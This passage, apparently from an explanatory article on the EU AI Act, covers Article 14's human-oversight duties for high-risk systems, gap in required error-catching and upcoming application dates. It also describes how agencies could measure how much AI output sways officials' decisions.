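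High-risk systems must also satisfy Article 14, which requires that people can oversee them effectively. It also contains the two-person rule for face matches and the warning about automation bias. According to the Commission, this human involvement is a duty for systems that are already high-risk and cannot be used to avoid that category. Article 14 does not specify how many errors the overseers must catch, so a provider could supply good instructions and an override button without anyone knowing whether officials correct the system's mistakes.

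None of these duties applies yet. Under a 2026 amendment, the rules for the listed high-risk uses begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. The European Commission gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities.

An agency could measure how much its system influences decisions by withholding the output in a random sample of cases and comparing the decisions, much as the child-protection trial did. It could also have officials record an initial decision before they see the output. Neither the SCHUFA ruling nor the AI Act's exemption requires either method.
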